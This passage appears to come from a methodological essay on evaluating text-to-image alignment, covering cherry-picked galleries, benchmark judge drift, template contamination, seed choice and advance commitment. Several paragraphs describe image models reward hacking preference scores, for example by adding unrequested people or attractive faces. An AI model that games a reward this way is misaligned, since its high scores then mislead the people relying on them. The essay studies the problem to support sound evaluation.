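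The rewards did little to discourage such defects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with a visible defect and one without. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, hardly better than guessing. A widely used aesthetic score favored the clean image in 42% of pairs. ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards they tested, reached 68%, with ties counted as half.

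On a separate benchmark called WISE, however, the HPS model scored higher for realism than the base model, 0.45 to 0.36. When Hong and colleagues added a reward that penalised defects, realism rose further to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. An author who chose between these two models by how striking their pictures looked might well pick the less realistic one.

Raters who compare single images in pairs tend to favour a strong style. In a human study for *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), raters saw six anonymous images for each prompt and tended to choose the most distinctive one over the one that best matched the text. A model that makes everything glossy could therefore win many paired comparisons. Its uniform style is easier to see when several of its images, made from prompts that call for different looks,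 are shown together. If a pencil sketch, a foggy street and a passport photo all come out vivid and glossy, the model no longer follows part of the prompt.

Including people in an image is a common shortcut to a high score. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, trained a model for 500 steps on HPSv3, a later version of HPS. When they prompted it for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the model added an unrequested person, and the image still scored highly. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, could outscore OpenAI's much stronger GPT Image 2 if the prompt asked Stable Diffusion for an attractive face and GPT Image 2 for an unattractive one. A gallery of portraits is therefore weak evidence of general improvement.

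Average scores can hide reward hacking as well, since a large gain on one score can outweigh losses on others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how often an image beats the baseline's on every score at once. The paper's own method did so for 48.0% of images with two scores and 17.1% with four, although people preferred its images nearly 80% of the time. The scores measure different things and often disagree, so the low figure doesn't prove reward hacking. But it does show that a method can beat the baseline on all four average scores even when few of its individual images are better on all four.

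### What a fair grid looks like

A fair grid shows several seeds for each prompt, and the author doesn't choose among them. Eight prompts with four seeds each make 32 pairs of images, which fit on a large page. The author should tune both models' settings on prompts that aren't in the grid and state those settings in the caption. If one system includes a prompt rewriter or image picker, the other should have it too, unless the comparison is meant to test that component.

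The grid should also contain wins, losses and ties in the same proportions as the full test. For Bhatnagar's two models, 32 pairs would include about 10 where only the aligned model is correct, 1 where only the base model is, 12 where both are and 9 where neither is. Such a grid looks much less impressive than a page of wins, even though the method raised the success rate from 40% to 68%. It also shows readers what both models still get wrong.

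Drawing the pairs at random doesn't guarantee these proportions. Even if the pairs were independent, 37% of random grids of this size would contain no loss. Seeds for the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, so the totals vary more when the grid has only eight prompts. A program can instead draw sets of eight prompts at random and print the first set whose totals come close to the measured ones. The author can publish the program and put the full counts in the caption.

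For claims about preference, raters' choices rather than correctness determine whether a pair is a win or a loss, and a pair is a tie if the raters had no preference. For claims about variety, four seeds are rather few, and the caption should name the attribute readers are meant to compare. A claim that a method improves several things may need more than one grid, because the same pair can be a win for following the prompt and a loss for realism.

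## Fixed prompt sets

A published prompt set stops authors from choosing prompts after seeing the results. If a paper reports a score over every prompt on a public list, the failures count towards it, and other researchers can run the same list on their own models. But authors still decide which seeds to use, what settings each model gets, whether to run the whole list, and who or what judges the images. They also decide which prompt set to report, and there are now well over a dozen.

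### DrawBench, PartiPrompts and GenEval

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced DrawBench to compare Imagen with four rival models. DrawBench has 200 prompts in 11 categories, such as colours, counting, positions, lettering, rare words and misspelled prompts. Some prompts come from Reddit, from the first DALL-E, and from work by the psychologist Gary Marcus and others. For each prompt, raters see eight images from each of two models. They pick the set with the better image quality and the set that fits the text better, or say they are indifferent. The Imagen images were random samples without reranking, and raters preferred them to those of all four rivals. But the Imagen team also assembled the prompts, so this first result still depended on their choices. The list constrains later users more because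 they had no say in it.

The Google team that built Parti released PartiPrompts in the same year. Each of its roughly 1,600 prompts is labeled with a subject, such as animals or vehicles, and a main challenge, such as quantity or perspective. About 7% of the prompts came from earlier papers. At least one, about a sloth in front of a van with flowers painted on it, matches a prompt that the team had refined on Parti, so a fixed set can contain prompts that suit a particular model. PartiPrompts also has no standard judge, so two papers can report results on it that aren't comparable. The Parti team had people compare images side by side, while other researchers used a program to score how well images matched the text.

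*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) provides both a set of prompts and an automatic method for scoring the images. Its 553 prompts come from six templates filled with random objects, colours, numbers and positions: 80 are for one object, 99 for two, 80 for two to four of the same object, 94 for an object in a given colour, 100 for two objects in a given position, and 100 for two objects in different colours. An object detector finds the objects, counts them and compares their positions. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, then identifies the colours. An image counts as correct only if it matches every part of the prompt, and the overall score is the average of the six task scores.

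Ghosh and colleagues checked this judge against people on 1,200 images. It agreed with individual annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% rate at which annotators agreed with one another. On images where all five annotators agreed, it matched them 91% of the time. The typical mistakes they listed involved objects with holes in them, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art.

All three sets mainly test how well models follow prompts. None has a test for harm or stereotypes, although the Parti team labelled the prompts about people separately to make such tests easier.

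### Using part of a prompt set

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use only part of a prompt list. In *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Boesel and colleagues (2024) had people compare SD3-Turbo, their faster version of Stable Diffusion 3, with other models. They dropped the "Basic" prompts from PartiPrompts to focus on complex ones, and report that they then kept every fourth prompt, 128 in all. Each model made four images per prompt.

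This subset is legitimate in most respects. The selection rule doesn't depend on how any image turned out, every model got the same prompts, and the paper includes the full list. Leaving out the basic prompts narrows the claim to harder requests, but the researchers disclosed that. The results weren't all favorable either, since SD3-Turbo followed prompts slightly less well than the slower model it came from.

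The stated rule doesn't produce 128 prompts, however. According to the Parti team, the two easiest challenge labels, one of which is "Basic", together cover about a third of the 1,600 prompts. Removing only "Basic" should therefore leave at least about 1,070, and taking every fourth one would give at least about 267. Sauer and colleagues may have taken every eighth prompt or applied another filter they didn't mention. There's no sign that they picked prompts by their results, but readers can't reconstruct the list from the rule and have to rely on the printed one.

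Even a mechanical rule leaves some room for choice. "Every fourth prompt" can start at the first, second, third or fourth, which gives four different subsets. Suppose two models are equally good, each subset has 128 prompts, and raters make one comparison per prompt. The win rate will vary between subsets with a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, so an author who tried all four and reported the best would report a win rate of 54.6% on average. The author should therefore fix both the rule and the starting point before generating any images.

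A small subset also leaves a wide margin of error. Using the same procedure, Sauer and colleagues found that raters preferred their model with DPO, the preference-tuning method, to a version without it 56% of the time. Raters saw each prompt about four times, so the figure rests on roughly 512 choices. If these were independent, the 95% interval would run from 52% to 60%. If raters always agreed about a given prompt, there would be only 128 independent results, and the interval would run from 47% to 65%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The researchers add that DPO helps even more when the model takes several steps, but they support this only with pictures.

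Leaving out one kind of prompt can noticeably change a result. Saharia and colleagues also showed raters an Imagen picture and a real photograph for the same everyday caption, and asked which looked more real. Raters chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% of the time when the researchers removed captions that mentioned people. The researchers reported both figures, so readers could see that Imagen was weaker at drawing people, which they couldn't have learned from the second figure alone.

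### Gecko: different prompts, different winners

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, by Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is the most thorough test of how much a ranking depends on the prompts and on the question raters are asked. They collected about 108,000 annotations of images from four models, using about 2,000 prompts split equally into two sets. For Gecko(R), they resampled prompts from existing datasets to cover a wider range of skills. For Gecko(S), they listed 12 skills and 36 sub-skills, had a language model write prompts for most of them, and checked the results by hand. The sub-skills for lettering, for example, include long texts, gibberish and typefaces.

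Raters scored how well the image matched the prompt overall, marked word by word whether it fitted, answered questions about individual details, or chose between two models' images side by side. The table gives the average scores for the first three methods, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Gecko(R): overall | Gecko(R): by word | Gecko(R): questions | Gecko(S): overall | Gecko(S): by word | Gecko(S): questions |
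|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

SDXL has the highest score in all three columns for Gecko(R), and Muse has the highest in all three for Gecko(S). A paper that used only Gecko(R) would have named a different winner from one that used only Gecko(S). Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four, is second on Gecko(R) by overall match and by word but last on the questions about details. On Gecko(S), it is last in all three columns.

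Some of these leads could be due to chance, so Wiles and colleagues compared the models prompt by prompt with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and counted a difference only if the p-value was below 0.001. By this standard, SDXL and Muse performed about equally well on Gecko(R). With the side-by-side ratings included, Muse lost two of its 12 comparisons on Gecko(R) and none on Gecko(S), so the researchers, who worked at Google, judged Google's Muse the best model overall. Their threshold is strict, so two models that don't differ significantly aren't necessarily equal.

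Raters agreed less when they compared images side by side. For ratings of single images, Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.5 in all but one case, and usually highest for the two detailed methods. For side-by-side choices, it was below 0.5 in six of 12 comparisons between models. The detailed ratings may have been more reliable because raters judge one thing at a time, while in a side-by-side choice they have to decide which of several faults matters more. Raters will also disagree, however carefully they look, when two images are about equally good. For individual prompts, the single-image ratings predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time.

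Some prompts were hard to judge by any method. Raters may not know what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like, and may disagree about what makes a sculpture futuristic. Wiles and colleagues made a "reliable" subset of the prompts on which raters disagreed relatively little for every model and every single-image method. This left 531 prompts from Gecko(R) and 725 from Gecko(S). On the Gecko(S) subset, all four methods ranked the models the same way.

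They chose this subset after seeing the ratings, which is normally a warning sign, but they selected prompts by how much raters agreed, not by which model won. The selection can still affect the ranking because, as they point out, it may favour easier prompts, which would reduce the advantage of a model that excels at unusual requests. To address this, they also published results for the full set.

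They also checked automatic judges against the ranking that people gave on the reliable prompts. CLIP sometimes ranked the worse model higher. The other judges never did, but most of them missed some real differences or found differences that people hadn't.

### How GenEval's judge drifted

A prompt set's automatic judge usually stays the same while image models improve. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GenEval's judge had kept up. Eight models each generated one image for each of the 553 prompts, and the six models that support rewriting did so again from rewritten prompts. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The results without rewriting were as follows.

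| Model | Correct, by GenEval's judge | Correct, by people | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

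(Kamath and colleagues subtract before rounding.)

The judge was accurate to within about three points for the two oldest models, but it underrated Gemini by 17.7 points. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The likely cause is that GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which a dining table, for example, usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. The detector often fails to recognise objects that newer models draw differently.

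The error also distorts comparisons because it varies from model to model. GenEval's judge scored Gemini six points below Qwen-Image, while people found the two about equally good. An alignment method could raise a model's GenEval score just by making objects look more like those in the detector's training photographs. This may partly explain why the detector in Bhatnagar's study favoured the aligned model, which had been trained on a GenEval reward.

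Kamath and colleagues also show how much settings can affect results on a fixed list of prompts. When Flux received a longer, rewritten version of each prompt, the share of its images that people judged correct rose from 73.1% to 95.3%, with no change to the model. Qwen-Image gained only 2.4 points from rewriting. Flux was 19 points behind Qwen-Image when neither model used rewritten prompts and half a point ahead when both did. An author could put either model ahead by rewriting the prompts for that model alone.

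With rewriting, people judged at least 94.8% of images correct for each of the four newest models, so GenEval has little room left to tell strong models apart. Many papers still report improvements of two or three points on it. If each model makes one image per prompt and gets about 80% right, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models is nearly five points, though somewhat smaller in practice because both models are given the same prompts.

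*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on a newer image model, compared six recent models' GenEval scores with their standing on LMArena. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 was the strongest on LMArena but only in the middle on GenEval. Boogu-Image's developers released a version that scored 0.85 on GenEval, which they considered stronger than another version that scored 0.92. These results are weaker evidence of drift because LMArena measures preference, not how well a model follows prompts.

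### What GenEval 2 changes

Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 prompts. They still come from templates, but they cover more objects, including 20 that are absent from the photographs used to train GenEval's detector. Each prompt also combines more requirements, between three and ten. For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. In the original human study, the best model satisfied every requirement for only 35.8% of the prompts.

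The new judge, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per requirement and records the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the right answer. It then combines the $N$ probabilities in two ways:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates what share of the requirements the image satisfies. The geometric mean (GM) falls sharply if any one fails, so Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the whole image is correct. If an image's probabilities of satisfying three requirements are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, its AM is 0.63 and its GM is 0.43.

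The GM scores a randomly chosen correct image higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt. But for all eight models, the average GM was higher than the share of images that people judged fully correct. For Gemini, the average GM was 44.6% and the share was 31.0%. The two measures ranked the models in almost the same order.

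Kamath and colleagues tested whether the new judge would drift too by using three generations of the vision-language model Qwen-VL as the judge. With VQAScore, each generation judged images from older image models well but did progressively worse on images from models released after it. Soft-TIFA, which asks separate questions, reduced this decline. They warn that Soft-TIFA may still drift over a longer period, and recommend judges with public weights over commercial ones such as GPT-4o, which can change or disappear. Replacing an outdated judge makes old scores incomparable with new ones unless researchers kept the old images and can rescore them.

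### The same method on four prompt sets

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) shows both how far GenEval's judge has drifted and how much can depend on the choice of prompt set. It describes a system that turns a prompt into a checklist and tests each image against it. If an image fails, the system edits it or generates a new one, up to a limit of 32 images.

GenEval's judge rejected 227 of EPIC's images. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a much newer model, recheck them, and it accepted 190 (84%), including all 19 for prompts that asked only for one or two objects, with no colour, number or position. If GPT-5.5 was right every time and every image the judge had passed was correct, EPIC's score would be about 98% instead of 90%. That is an upper limit, because nobody checked the images that had passed and GPT-5.5 can be too lenient. Rival systems might also have gained from an audit, but the researchers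 audited only their own system's failures.

Mun and colleagues compared EPIC with several other ways of using the same image model. One picks the best of 32 images, and two others, T2I-Copilot and RAISE, also check and revise their images. UniGenBench++ has 600 prompts in everyday language. The first three rows give scores in per cent, and the last gives VQAScore on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompt set | Single image | Best of 32 | T2I-Copilot | RAISE | EPIC |
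|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 85.0 | 96.4 | 86.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GenEval 2 (GM) | 34.2 | 41.6 | 36.6 | 52.2 | 71.5 |
| UniGenBench++ | 81.1 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| DrawBench | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.855 | 0.898 | 0.896 |

EPIC is far ahead on GenEval 2 and well behind on GenEval. T2I-Copilot comes first on UniGenBench++, but on GenEval 2 it is hardly better than a single image. EPIC's score on UniGenBench++ did not differ significantly from any other method's. In a blinded study on DrawBench, people had no significant preference between EPIC and any of the other four methods for image quality or for following the prompt.

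This likely has several causes. On GenEval, EPIC usually accepted its first or second image, while best-of-32 always made 32. Its gain on GenEval 2 came mostly from counting, where its score rose from 57.6% to 85.0%, and counting matters less in ordinary requests. EPIC also checks some requirements with a larger model from the same family as GenEval 2's judge, so the two may miss the same mistakes, as pickers and judges often do. Mun and colleagues published all four results and acknowledge that EPIC's gains are less consistent on natural-language prompts. Readers would not have seen this inconsistency if they had reported only GenEval 2, where EPIC doubled the score.

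Their results also show that the choice of seed can change the score on a fixed list. They ran 240 of the GenEval 2 prompts with five seeds. The standard deviation of the score for single images was 1.9 points, so an author who ran five seeds and reported the best would gain about 2.2 points on average. That gain is as large as many improvements that papers report on GenEval. The choice of seed couldn't explain EPIC's 16-point lead over RAISE, which held for all five seeds.

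### Training on a benchmark's templates

Once a prompt set is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. *Boogu-Image-0.1* warns that the large collections used for training often include public test sets. Templates make the problem harder to avoid, because developers can also train on other prompts built from the same template. GenEval's template for two objects in different colours allows more than half a million combinations, of which the test uses 100. A developer could remove those 100 from the training data and still train on thousands of prompts that differ only in the objects and colours.

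*Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) measured this effect. BLIP3o-60k, a public training set of about 60,000 images made with GPT-4o, contains about 7,000 examples that closely follow GenEval's templates. A model scored 84.95 on GenEval after ordinary training on the full set, and 80.88 when retrained without those examples. Its score on DPG-Bench, a set of longer and more complex prompts, hardly changed. The examples therefore raised the GenEval score by about four points without improving how well the model followed other kinds of prompt.

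Such a model may really have become better at drawing, say, a green dog beside a red chair. Improving a specific skill is a legitimate aim of alignment, but authors then need a second prompt set to show that the improvement extends to prompts that don't follow the template.

### Changing the prompts

Fresh prompts would make it much harder for developers to prepare for a particular test. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates its prompts. The researchers split 14,845 detailed image descriptions into parts such as subject, setting, lighting and composition. A program combines these parts at random, following rules for difficulty, and a language model turns each combination into a prompt. For tests of prompt-following, the language model also writes a checklist for the judge. The parts allow about a trillion combinations.

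Wang and colleagues used the generator to show that merely tuning a model's settings on a fixed set can mislead. They made four sets of 500 prompts and tried 26 settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the first. Measured by VQAScore, the setting that did best on the first set kept only 14% of its gain over the default on two of the other sets, and did worse than the default on the third. It ranked between 21st and 23rd of the 26 settings on these three sets. Since all four sets came from the same generator, the gain must have been specific to the first set of prompts or due to luck. The 14% figure doesn't show how large the original gain was, and if it was tiny, random variation could explain most of the loss. In either case, anyone who tuned and tested on the first set would have reported an improvement that hardly existed on the others.

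When the prompts change, scores from different dates are no longer comparable. If a model gets 70% right in March and its successor gets 75% in June, the June prompts may simply have been easier. Wang and colleagues deal with this by giving two models the same 15 new prompts at a time and updating each model's rating, much as in chess. A new model needs about 450 images before its rating settles. The rating shows only how a model compares with the others, not how often it succeeds. In simulations, the ranking usually came close to the true order, with a correlation of about 0.9 or higher after 3,000 rounds. When related prompts came in clusters that favoured some models, the correlation stayed at about 0.6.

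Even with new prompts, the judge can still make mistakes. The system's automatic judges agreed exactly with people on 81% of 450 comparisons. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a judge that writes its own questions for any prompt and image, so models can be tested on prompts from real users, which rarely fit a template. The judge learned entirely from a larger model's answers, though, so it may have inherited that model's mistakes.

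Research teams can keep results somewhat comparable by running a fixed set alongside the new prompts and by retesting the base model each time the prompts change. For an alignment method, retesting the base model matters more than keeping the fixed set, because the claim is about the difference between two models, and both can generate images from the same new prompts.

A generator also lets authors choose among prompt sets, which fixed sets were meant to prevent. An author could generate ten sets of 500 prompts, compare two equally good models on each, and publish the most favourable result. With one comparison per prompt, the reported win rate would average about 53.4%, and readers would see only a fresh, random set of prompts. To prevent this, the author can commit to the generator's version and random seed before running either model, and publish the prompts afterwards.

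## Disclosing seeds and fixing choices in advance

Even with a published prompt set, authors are free to choose the seeds, which made a difference of about two points in Mun and colleagues' tests. Disclosing the seeds removes some of this freedom, and committing to seeds and other choices before generating any test images removes much more.

### Some seeds are better than others

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* tested whether seeds are interchangeable or whether a seed that does well on one set of prompts tends to do well on others. The researchers ran 22,512 prompts with every seed from 0 to 1,023 on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, which produced about 46 million images. They compared the seeds by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real photographs in the mean and covariance of an image-recognition network's responses. Lower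 is better, and two identical sets would score 0.

On Stable Diffusion 2.0, with 10,000 prompts per seed, the best of 1,024 seeds (seed 469) had an FID of 21.60 and the worst (seed 696) had 31.97. The best and worst of that many seeds would differ somewhat by luck alone, so the repeat on another 10,000 prompts matters more. The ranking largely held there, although the researchers show this only in plots and give no correlation.

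A seed that is good by one measure may not be good by another. The researchers searched 1,024 seeds for "golden" ones that ranked in the top quarter by both FID and HPS v2, which predicts human preference. They found 65 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 67 for SDXL Turbo, close to the 64 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. So there seems to be no generally good seed, and an author would have to search for one that suits the claim.

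In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds, made 480 images with each of five seeds, and had a vision-language model count the objects. The seeds produced the right number in 41.0%, 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3% of images. The best and worst seeds differed by 12.7 points, while five equally good seeds would typically differ by about 5. Most of the excess comes from one unusually good seed, since chance could explain the spread among the other four. On 120 images of new kinds of object, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%.

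The likely reason is layout, since each seed tends to put objects in particular parts of the picture and some arrangements leave more room than others. When Li and colleagues asked for two objects, images from seed 50 tended to show them side by side on a diagonal, and 14 of 16 were correct. Images from seed 23 often squeezed them into a small area, and only three were correct.

Choosing seeds can improve a model's results much as an alignment method would. Li and colleagues tried 100 seeds on a set of practice prompts and kept the three best. On new prompts, these seeds raised Stable Diffusion 2.1's counting accuracy from 37.5% to 43.0% and PixArt-α's from 34.3% to 40.3%, with no change to either model. Running the base and aligned models on the same seeds doesn't remove this advantage if an author chose those seeds to suit the aligned model.

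Newer models still seem sensitive to the choice of seed, but less so. In *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026) ranked ten seeds by their preference scores on 100 DrawBench prompts and used the best three for the remaining prompts. The table shows the average ImageReward, another predicted preference score.

| Model | Random seeds | Best three of ten seeds | Gain |
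|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 Medium | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.04 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.01 |

The last three models date from 2024. Their gains are small compared with the difference of about 1.0 between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Large, and with so few test prompts, the smallest gain could be due to chance. A pool of ten seeds would also probably miss rare, extreme seeds, such as the best and worst of 1,024.

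### One seed for every prompt

Many researchers set one seed and use it for every prompt. If that seed has habits of its own, all the images share them, so a thousand images are not a thousand independent draws. Suppose a seed shifts the scores on all prompts by an amount with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the remaining luck on each prompt has variance $\sigma_e^2$. For a given set of $n$ prompts, the average score then varies between seeds by

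$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{one seed}}=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}\qquad\qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{separate seeds}}=\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

More prompts reduce both terms when each prompt has its own seed, but only the second term when they all share one.

The five success rates that Li and colleagues report for "four" objects imply a $\sigma_b$ of about 4.6 percentage points after allowing for chance, or a correlation of only about 0.01 between images with the same seed. But by Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula for correlated results, 1,000 images from one seed would be only as informative as about 92 independent ones, and no number of them could be more informative than about 100. Twelve would be equivalent to about 11. These figures are rough because they depend on five seeds, one kind of prompt and an old model.

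Qwen-Image, a model from 2025, shows a hint of the same effect. For IMPLICIT-Bench, Dai and colleagues ran every prompt with seeds 42, 1042 and 2042. They counted a scene as leaning towards the stereotype if the image from its open-ended prompt scored closer to the image made by requesting the stereotype than to the one made by requesting its opposite. According to one judge, 67.7% of the 1,831 scenes leaned towards the stereotype with seed 42, compared with 73.4% and 73.6% with the other two seeds. Luck on individual scenes would rarely produce a gap that large. However, the other two measures differed by at most 2.0 points between seeds, so the gap may partly come from how that judge scored the images from seed 42.

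The remedy costs nothing. A simple rule can give each prompt its own seeds, and the aligned and base models can still share them.

### Why averages look stable and galleries don't

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPrompter*, seem to contradict this. Their system rewrites prompts to restore what an image left out. They ran more than 1,000 prompts with five seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-dev, with and without rewriting, and used a program to answer questions about what each image contained. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.12 to 0.56 points across seeds. On FLUX-dev, rewriting raised the score from 79.7% to 84.3%, an improvement too large for the choice of seed to explain.

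Wu and colleagues call the influence of the seed negligible. They argue that luck averages out over so many prompts, which is surely right. Their other argument, that seeds mainly affect layout and have little effect on content, is less convincing for prompts about number or position, where the layout determines whether the image is correct. Their result would also fit a setup in which each seed only started a sequence of random numbers, so that every prompt received different noise and the seed could not have a consistent effect across prompts.

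Seed variation that is negligible in a large average can be substantial in a gallery. If the seed's effect is independent between prompts, a standard deviation of 0.56 points in the average over 1,060 prompts implies about 18 points for a typical single prompt. An author who tries five seeds and keeps the best gains 1.16 standard deviations on average.

| What the author chooses | Standard deviation between seeds | Average gain from the best of five |
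|---|---|---|
| One seed for all 1,060 prompts | 0.56 points | 0.65 points |
| One seed for a gallery of 12 prompts | 5.3 points | 6 points |
| A separate seed for each of the 12 prompts | 18 points per prompt | 21 points |

The last figure is probably too high, because no prompt can score above 100%. Even so, one model can have a stable benchmark score and a gallery that an author could easily manipulate. The second row shows that using one seed throughout a gallery removes most of the advantage of choosing, even if the author picks that seed after looking at the images.

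Results for individual prompts are similarly unstable in IMPLICIT-Bench. Dai and colleagues found that a scene's lean with one seed correlated at 0.62 with its lean with another. Averaging several seeds helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If single-seed results correlate at $r$, an average over $k$ seeds has a reliability of

$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

This is the expected correlation between that average and the average from $k$ new seeds. Three seeds give 0.83. Reaching 0.90 would take six, and 0.95 would take twelve. Three seeds are enough to sort scenes roughly by how stereotyped they are, but one seed is a poor basis for claims about a particular scene.

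Choosing prompts by results that vary from seed to seed, and then reporting those same results, exaggerates the effect. In a sample of 299 scenes that Dai and colleagues had kept because they leaned towards the stereotype, the average lean was 1.73 on the seeds used for selection and 1.20 on three new seeds. The average fell by nearly a third even though the prompts and the model were the same. An author who chooses prompts by their results therefore needs new seeds for the test.

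Averages over many prompts can also be too close to rank. In two runs with different seeds on the benchmark's 1,831 open-ended prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 had average stereotype scores of 3.15 and 3.22. That difference of 0.07 is larger than the 0.05 gap between Stable Diffusion 3 and the lowest-scoring model, Nano Banana 2, in the comparison of finished models.

### Forms of seed disclosure

If a paper doesn't disclose its seeds but the model is public, readers can still run the printed prompts with their own seeds. This tells them how often the model succeeds, but not whether the author chose the pictures. An undisclosed seed can sometimes be identified from the image. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* trained a program to tell from an image alone which of 1,024 seeds had produced it, and the program was right 99.99% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.0. It needed 9,000 training images per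 seed, so few readers would do this.

When an author lists seeds after choosing the pictures, readers can regenerate each picture and confirm that it came from the stated model and settings without retouching. They can't tell how many seeds the author tried, though gaps in the list are sometimes a clue. If a caption gives seeds 3, 17, 41 and 58, readers can generate the other 55 images between 0 and 58 and see whether they are worse. But common software accepts billions of seeds, and if the author picked from that whole range, the gaps don't show how many were tried.

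Using the same consecutive seeds for every prompt, such as 0 to 7, prevents the author from choosing seeds prompt by prompt and lets readers continue with seeds 8 to 15. The author can still decide how many seeds to show after seeing the results, or keep the seeds and change something else, such as the wording of the prompt. If each image has a 30% chance of success, seeds 0 to 3 will all succeed for only 0.8% of prompts. But if the author tries 100 wordings of a prompt, and each wording is an independent chance, there is a 56% probability that at least one will succeed on all four seeds.

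Zero isn't a neutral starting point either. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* reports that seed 0 on Stable Diffusion 2.0 sometimes adds a thick dark border to the left side of the picture. Developers also tend to know the low seeds well, so a team that has checked its progress on seeds 0 to 3 for months may have chosen the version of the model that looks best on them, without intending to cheat.

The strongest form of advance commitment is to draw the seeds at random after the plan is fixed, because the author can't have tuned the prompts or the model to seeds that nobody had drawn yet. Readers can regenerate the images and check them against the plan. An author could still draw several sets of seeds and report only one. To rule this out, the plan can specify a public source of random numbers, such as a future lottery draw, and a formula that turns the result into seeds for each prompt, so that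 anyone can compute them. An author could also abandon the study if the results were disappointing, so the plan has to be public before the draw.

All four forms can miss images that the author started but never finished. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that starts images from ten seeds, runs each for 10 of 50 steps, measures how strongly each unfinished image responds to the main nouns in the prompt, and completes only the best three. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this raised the average ImageReward on DrawBench from 0.01 to 0.28. An author using this method could truthfully write that the system completed three images and the gallery shows all three, without mentioning the seven it abandoned. The caption should give the number of seeds started as well as the number of images finished.

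### When a seed doesn't reproduce the image

A disclosed seed is useful only if it reproduces the same picture, which also depends on the hardware, the numerical settings, and whether the software generates the noise on the CPU or the GPU. PyTorch, the library behind most public image models, produces different random numbers from the same seed on the two. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* therefore gives the exact command used to set its seeds.

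Dai and colleagues go further and list the precision, steps and guidance scale for each public model, along with the versions of PyTorch and the other main libraries. Such a record takes a few lines. Without it, a reader who gets a different image can't tell whether the author misreported the seed or the reader's software differs.

Images from commercial services are harder to check. In the same study, the seeds for Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 set the starting noise. For OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, the seeds only varied the requests, so nobody can use them to reproduce a particular image. A company may also change the model or the prompt rewriter behind its service.

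Authors who test a service that doesn't let them set seeds can fix the number of requests instead. They can decide in advance to send each prompt four times on a stated date, keep every response in order, and count refusals as results. Readers can't regenerate those images, but they can repeat the procedure and compare success rates. If the authors have a stake in the result, a third party could send the requests.

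### A registered plan in practice

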